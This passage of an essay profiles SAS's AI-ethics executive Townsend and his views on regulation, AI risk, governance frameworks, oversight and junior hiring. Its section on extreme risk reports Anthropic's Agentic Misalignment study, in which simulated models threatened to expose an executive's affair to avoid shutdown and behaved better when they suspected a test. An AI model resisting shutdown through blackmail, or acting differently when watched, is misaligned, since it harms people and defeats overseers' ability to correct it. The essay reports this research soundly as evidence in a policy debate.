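SAS stood to gain from much of this because it was already selling or developing such tools. The statement closes with a section presenting SAS as "a mature voice" in AI. The proposals may still be good, and a vendor knows a good deal about what developers can measure. But SAS's commercial interest gives senators a reason to ask buyers and rejected applicants what they would want on the label.

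### When government should step in

In March 2023 Townsend told Axios that he doubted regulators could ever "outrun innovation" and questioned whether they should try. He said the government should let innovation happen, keep "a watchful eye" on it, and act to prevent undue harm when a technology reached a critical mass.

This approach spares small experiments from rules for problems that may never arise. But some people are harmed before the government acts, and by then companies may have built their business around the product. The approach is also in slight tension with his Senate statement, in which he argued that trustworthy AI begins "before the first line of code is written". The two views are compatible if developers take precautions from the start and the law comes later, but then the public depends on voluntary care during the early years. By November 2025 he was writing on SAS's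 blog that regulation was "necessary, but not sufficient", and that companies and individuals shared the responsibility.

### Extreme risk

Some researchers fear that AI could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which many AI experts signed in 2023, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Townsend told the Senate that doomsday predictions distracted from real harms in health care, banking and public safety. He thought that focusing on the "end of humanity" with "no evidence" was further eroding trust. But he also said it would be shortsighted to dismiss the concerns of so many experts. He wanted to study extreme threats "based on how probable they are" and spend most of the effort on present problems.

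The advisory committee had taken a similar position the month before in *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), which said that such arguments should not distract from existing risks or crowd out AI's benefits. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) called the evidence for catastrophic risk "for now, largely speculative", but recommended that the government's AI Safety Institute work on both near-term and long-term dangers. Townsend was a member at the time but was not among the six named contributors.

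When Townsend spoke at the University of North Carolina on 4 November 2025, he still expected neither a society in which computers do everything while "we just sit on the beach and write poems" nor one in which people are "subservient to droids", the Kenan Institute reported. In his own account of the talk, he worried more about power. He wrote that seven technology companies made up nearly 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, and that those with the most influence over AI would shape it according to their beliefs unless other people spoke up.

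Those who put extreme risk first can accept Townsend's forecast and still reject his priorities. An unlikely disaster can deserve attention if it is large enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of AI killing all eight billion people would mean an expected toll of eight million deaths, but Townsend's rule includes only the probability. Nor can anyone wait for direct evidence of extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it. In August 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, had urged the committee's AI Futures group to consider the whole range of risks. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) lists bias and discrimination alongside later dangers, beginning with misuse that could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years.

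The weakness of this reply is that nobody knows the probability. If it is one in a billion, the same calculation gives an expected toll of eight deaths, which present harms easily outweigh. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on whether there is evidence for the steps that might lead to a catastrophe.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. Instructions not to blackmail made it less common but did not stop it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 misbehaved less when it said it thought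 it was being tested, so such tests may make a model look safer than it is.

The executive was fictional, and Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. But a central fear about advanced AI is that a capable system will harm people in pursuit of a goal, even when it can correctly explain why it shouldn't, and some of the models chose to do that in the simulation. There is still no direct evidence that AI could cause extinction, but it is no longer fair to say there is "no evidence" of extreme risk. By Townsend's own rule, the subject now deserves a larger share of attention than it did in 2023.

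## Board roles and present position

EqualAI, the nonprofit that Miriam Vogel runs, gave Townsend a way to influence companies other than SAS and its customers. On the page for its podcast, *In AI We Trust?*, EqualAI now says it spreads AI literacy and helps companies, policymakers and institutions set up AI governance, which is a wider job than reducing bias.

EqualAI (2022) announced his board appointment on 31 May 2022, the month after SAS did. Vogel praised his understanding of how to reduce harm from AI. She also thanked SAS for taking "a position of leadership", so EqualAI evidently saw the appointment as a tie to the company as well as to Townsend. SAS's current biography lists him on the board.

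EqualAI's *Leadership*, an undated board list, is from when Townsend was still a director at SAS. Four of the seven members worked for companies that sell software: Townsend, Kathy Baxter of Salesforce and two executives of LivePerson, a customer engagement company. The others were Vogel, Susan Gonzales of AIandYou, and the chief lawyer of the Motion Picture Association. People who work for software companies know what a company can realistically do, but they may be slow to propose rules their employers would dislike.

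EqualAI also runs the Badge Program, a certification course that helps corporate leaders reduce bias in AI. According to EqualAI, Townsend guided participants alongside Victoria Espinel, who heads a software trade association. The course leads up to a yearly summit, where its members meet others working on responsible AI. Each summit is supposed to produce a paper, and Townsend co-wrote the first.

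### The 2023 white paper

*An Insider's Guide to Designing and Operationalizing a Responsible AI Governance Framework* came out in October 2023. Executives from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon Web Services, Verizon, SAS, PepsiCo, LivePerson and the defence company Northrop Grumman were among its authors, according to *EqualAI Releases 11 Principles for Responsible AI Governance* (Crouse, 2023). EqualAI names Townsend, Espinel and Dawn Bloxwich as co-authors but does not say who wrote which part.

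Five of the paper's eleven principles closely match SAS's own: privacy, transparency, robustness, accountability and a focus on people. Many organisations make the same commitments, so the overlap doesn't show that Townsend supplied them. Some of the other principles, such as professional development and involving employees, are closer to management practices than to ethical principles.

A company following the paper first gets the support of its board or top executives. It then surveys the AI it has and expects to have, writes principles that fit its values, and sets up the people and procedures to apply them. The paper groups these steps under six "pillars": values and principles, clear lines of responsibility, documentation, defined processes, reviews by different stakeholders, and continued measurement.

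Suppose a phone company wants software to decide which new customers must pay a $200 deposit. The company's principles might include not charging anyone more because of where they were born. One senior executive would be responsible for AI governance and would answer to a committee. Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) listed this arrangement among the paper's most notable suggestions. Staff would document the data behind the model and keep it switched off until it had passed agreed tests. During the stakeholder review, a group that helps recent immigrants might point out that newcomers have no local credit history, so the model could mistake them for bad payers.

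The company could check whether the group was right by tracking who pays. Say it charges the deposit to 1,000 recent immigrants and 1,000 other customers. A year later, 950 of the immigrants have paid every bill on time, compared with 700 of the others. The company has charged deposits to many good payers in both groups, but the model was wrong about the immigrants more often, which gives the executive in charge a reason to change it.

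The paper also suggests tying pay and promotion to reducing AI risk. But if the phone company pays its managers a bonus for receiving few complaints, they will have a reason to discourage complaints, contrary to the paper's aim that employees feel free to raise concerns. A bonus for finding and fixing faults would work better.

Its definition of responsible AI is harder to apply. It says such AI should be "safe, inclusive, and effective for all possible end users" and should reduce the risks of "any unintended use case". No product could meet that definition if it were taken literally, and the paper itself says that companies can't reach "zero risk". The definition also leaves out the people most at risk from software like SAS's, such as loan applicants, because they aren't its end users. The paper partly makes up for this by recommending that stakeholder reviews include underrepresented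 and marginalised communities.

To support its claim that responsible AI is good for business, EqualAI cited a Cisco survey in which 65 per cent of consumers had lost trust in organisations over their use of AI. This is weak evidence, since people can keep using a phone company they distrust.

Axios counted more than 40 other organisations, frameworks and policy papers in the field and wondered whether this one would "simply add to the clutter". Vogel replied, in effect, that companies still lacked practical instructions. She said NIST's guidance on AI risk went much of the way towards putting principles into practice, "but not all of the way".

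The white paper did not finish that job either. The next summit, in 2024, again dealt with the difficulty of putting good practice into effect, according to EqualAI's *Responsible AI Summit*. *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that participants discussed how to establish and evaluate measures of AI governance. A company needs such measures to tell whether the framework is working.

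EqualAI was originally concerned with unconscious bias but has since turned its attention to company directors. Its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) offers them a "blueprint for leveraging AI and safeguarding against liability". EqualAI does not say what part Townsend played in this change of emphasis.

### Directors, charities and a medical journal

Competent Boards, which trains company directors, lists Townsend among its faculty, but its page does not give his subject or the dates of his teaching. In an interview with CIO&Leader, he said boards seldom discuss data lineage, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. He said they discuss the company's most consequential models and how much risk it can absorb, and a model card gives them enough detail for that. Below board level, he said, lineage matters a great deal. A hospital, for example, has to know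 whether patients agreed to the use of their records.

This division of labour is sensible as long as staff report problems to their superiors. A director who sees only the card has to rely on someone more junior to notice that the consent forms are missing.

Townsend has also volunteered as an account director for the Taproot Foundation, leading volunteer teams that advise Chicago-area nonprofits. A 2024 SXSW biography describes this role in the present tense, but his current SAS biography doesn't mention it, so he may have stopped.

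His current SAS biography says he has "been published in JAMA", the journal of the American Medical Association. It gives no title, date or co-authors, so the subject of the article and his share in it are unknown. JAMA prints opinion pieces and letters as well as research, so the credit alone does not show that he has done medical research.

### Vice President of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact

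Townsend is now Vice President of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact at SAS, a title he probably received in early 2026. The Kenan Institute called him vice president of the SAS Data Ethics Practice when he spoke in Chapel Hill in November 2025, and AI Magazine used the same title in February 2026. His SAS author page still listed the old title on 12 March, but CIO&Leader was using the new one by 20 March.

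The biographical note under *Reflecting on responsible innovation* (Townsend, 2025) seems to show him with the new title four months earlier, but SAS apparently attaches an author's latest biography to old posts, so the note describes his job now. SAS itself is inconsistent about his title. Its July 2026 press release, *For agentic AI ROI, invest in human judgment*, called him "Vice President, Data Ethics", and a distribution service reposted the release on 2 September. He probably still held the job in December 2026, though that is an inference from the September text.

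SAS's biography lists the five parts of his organisation but does not describe them. One is the Data & AI Ethics Practice, formerly the Data Ethics Practice, which he has led since 2021. Another, AI & Society, probably includes the volunteer projects he took over in 2023. It may also include work with AI4ALL, a nonprofit that brings students into AI, since he has written on SAS's blog about their joint projects.

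AI Governance Advisory appears to help other organisations. Townsend told CIO&Leader that many of them now want to form AI oversight committees, and that SAS shares what it has learned from setting up such committees. The fourth part, Standards, Regulations & Risk Intelligence, presumably follows the laws and technical standards that apply to SAS and its customers. Accessible & Adaptive AI deals at least partly with accessibility, which means making software usable by people with disabilities, such as a blind analyst who needs to read a chart.

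Townsend also hears from colleagues who want to use AI in their work. According to ITPro, he told reporters in 2025 about two recent requests, one of them to use ChatGPT to plan customer accounts. SAS has not said in his biography whether the longer title brought him more staff or more authority over such requests.

### Why he prefers "trustworthy"

Townsend now says "trustworthy AI" where he and SAS used to say "responsible AI". He argued on The Bridgecast that "no one is going to sign up for irresponsible", and that the word "responsible" had become caught up in arguments about AI doom and resistance to technology. He thinks trust addresses the question of whether people will use AI at all. The change is recent and incomplete, as he called his November 2025 talk "Responsible Innovation, Responsible Innovators" and its announcement quoted him as favouring "trustworthy and responsible innovation".

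No one would sign up for untrustworthy AI either, so his first reason applies just as well to "trustworthy", the word he prefers. Avoiding a political quarrel is a better reason. But "responsible" invites people to ask who is responsible, whereas a company can call its software trustworthy without naming anyone who will answer for its mistakes. EqualAI's white paper called for one senior executive to be responsible.

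People can also trust software that isn't trustworthy. They may trust a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in a confident tone more than one that expresses uncertainty. A company that wants to know whether its AI is trustworthy therefore has to test how the AI behaves, because a survey of users only shows whether they trust it.

In the July 2026 release, Townsend said human oversight must not be "a ceremonial checkpoint" after the software has done everything else. He wants a "human in the lead", meaning that people help decide how a company designs and uses a system, especially where it could do serious damage. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", can describe much less involvement. For example, an insurance clerk who has to review 480 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has one minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. With people in the lead, someone decides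 beforehand which claims the software may settle alone and gives the clerk enough time for the rest.

He is also cautious about generative AI, the kind that writes text or computer code. He told CIO&Leader that companies should question using it for work where they can't afford mistakes, because its output is probabilistic and 95 per cent accuracy isn't enough. He would rather combine it with older predictive models, which SAS has sold for decades. But those are probabilistic too, and a loan model will always be wrong about some borrowers. It would be more useful to ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would catch it.

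The question becomes more pressing with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a ten-step task without error only about 60 per cent of the time. Townsend asks what data agents can reach, whether they can leave the company's systems and what they bring back. He also asks what happens to staff who can suddenly do two, three or five times as much work. Their employer could reward them with more freedom or just expect more.

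### The warning about junior staff

A third possibility is that the employer stops hiring beginners. Townsend warned on The Bridgecast that experienced people who use AI heavily can produce so much that junior staff seem unnecessary. "What happens when those senior people leave?" he asked. They take their knowledge with them, and no junior staff have been learning the job.

The damage would take years to appear. For example, a firm might have 12 senior engineers and lose two each year. If it hires two beginners a year and each takes six years to become senior, the number of senior engineers stays level. If the firm then hires no beginners for five years, the juniors it already has still replace everyone who leaves during the first six years. The firm starts hiring again in year six, but nobody is ready for promotion from year seven through year eleven, and by the end of year eleven it has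 two senior engineers left.

A single firm could avoid the shortage by recruiting experienced people from its competitors. That stops working if the competitors have also stopped training beginners, and each firm has a reason to let the others pay for the training. The warning also assumes that companies will still need human experts in ten years. If AI improves enough to replace senior engineers too, the shortage will matter less to the firm, although its former employees may be no better off. Townsend also said that if AI agents increase a country's output but leave behind the people who used to produce it, "we will have missed the boat by a long shot".

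*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) offers some evidence for the first half of his argument. It found a relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Companies hiring fewer beginners would produce such a decline, but it could also come from young people leaving these jobs or avoiding them. The study can't yet show whether firms will run short of experts, since people who were 22 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are only about 26 now.

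Townsend's practical advice may make the problem worse. In the same interview he told companies to start by giving AI small, repetitive and laborious tasks, which he calls "pearls". This is a cautious way to adopt a new technology, but beginners often learn a trade by doing such tasks. A company that follows his advice and also wants experts in ten years will have to find another way to train its junior staff.
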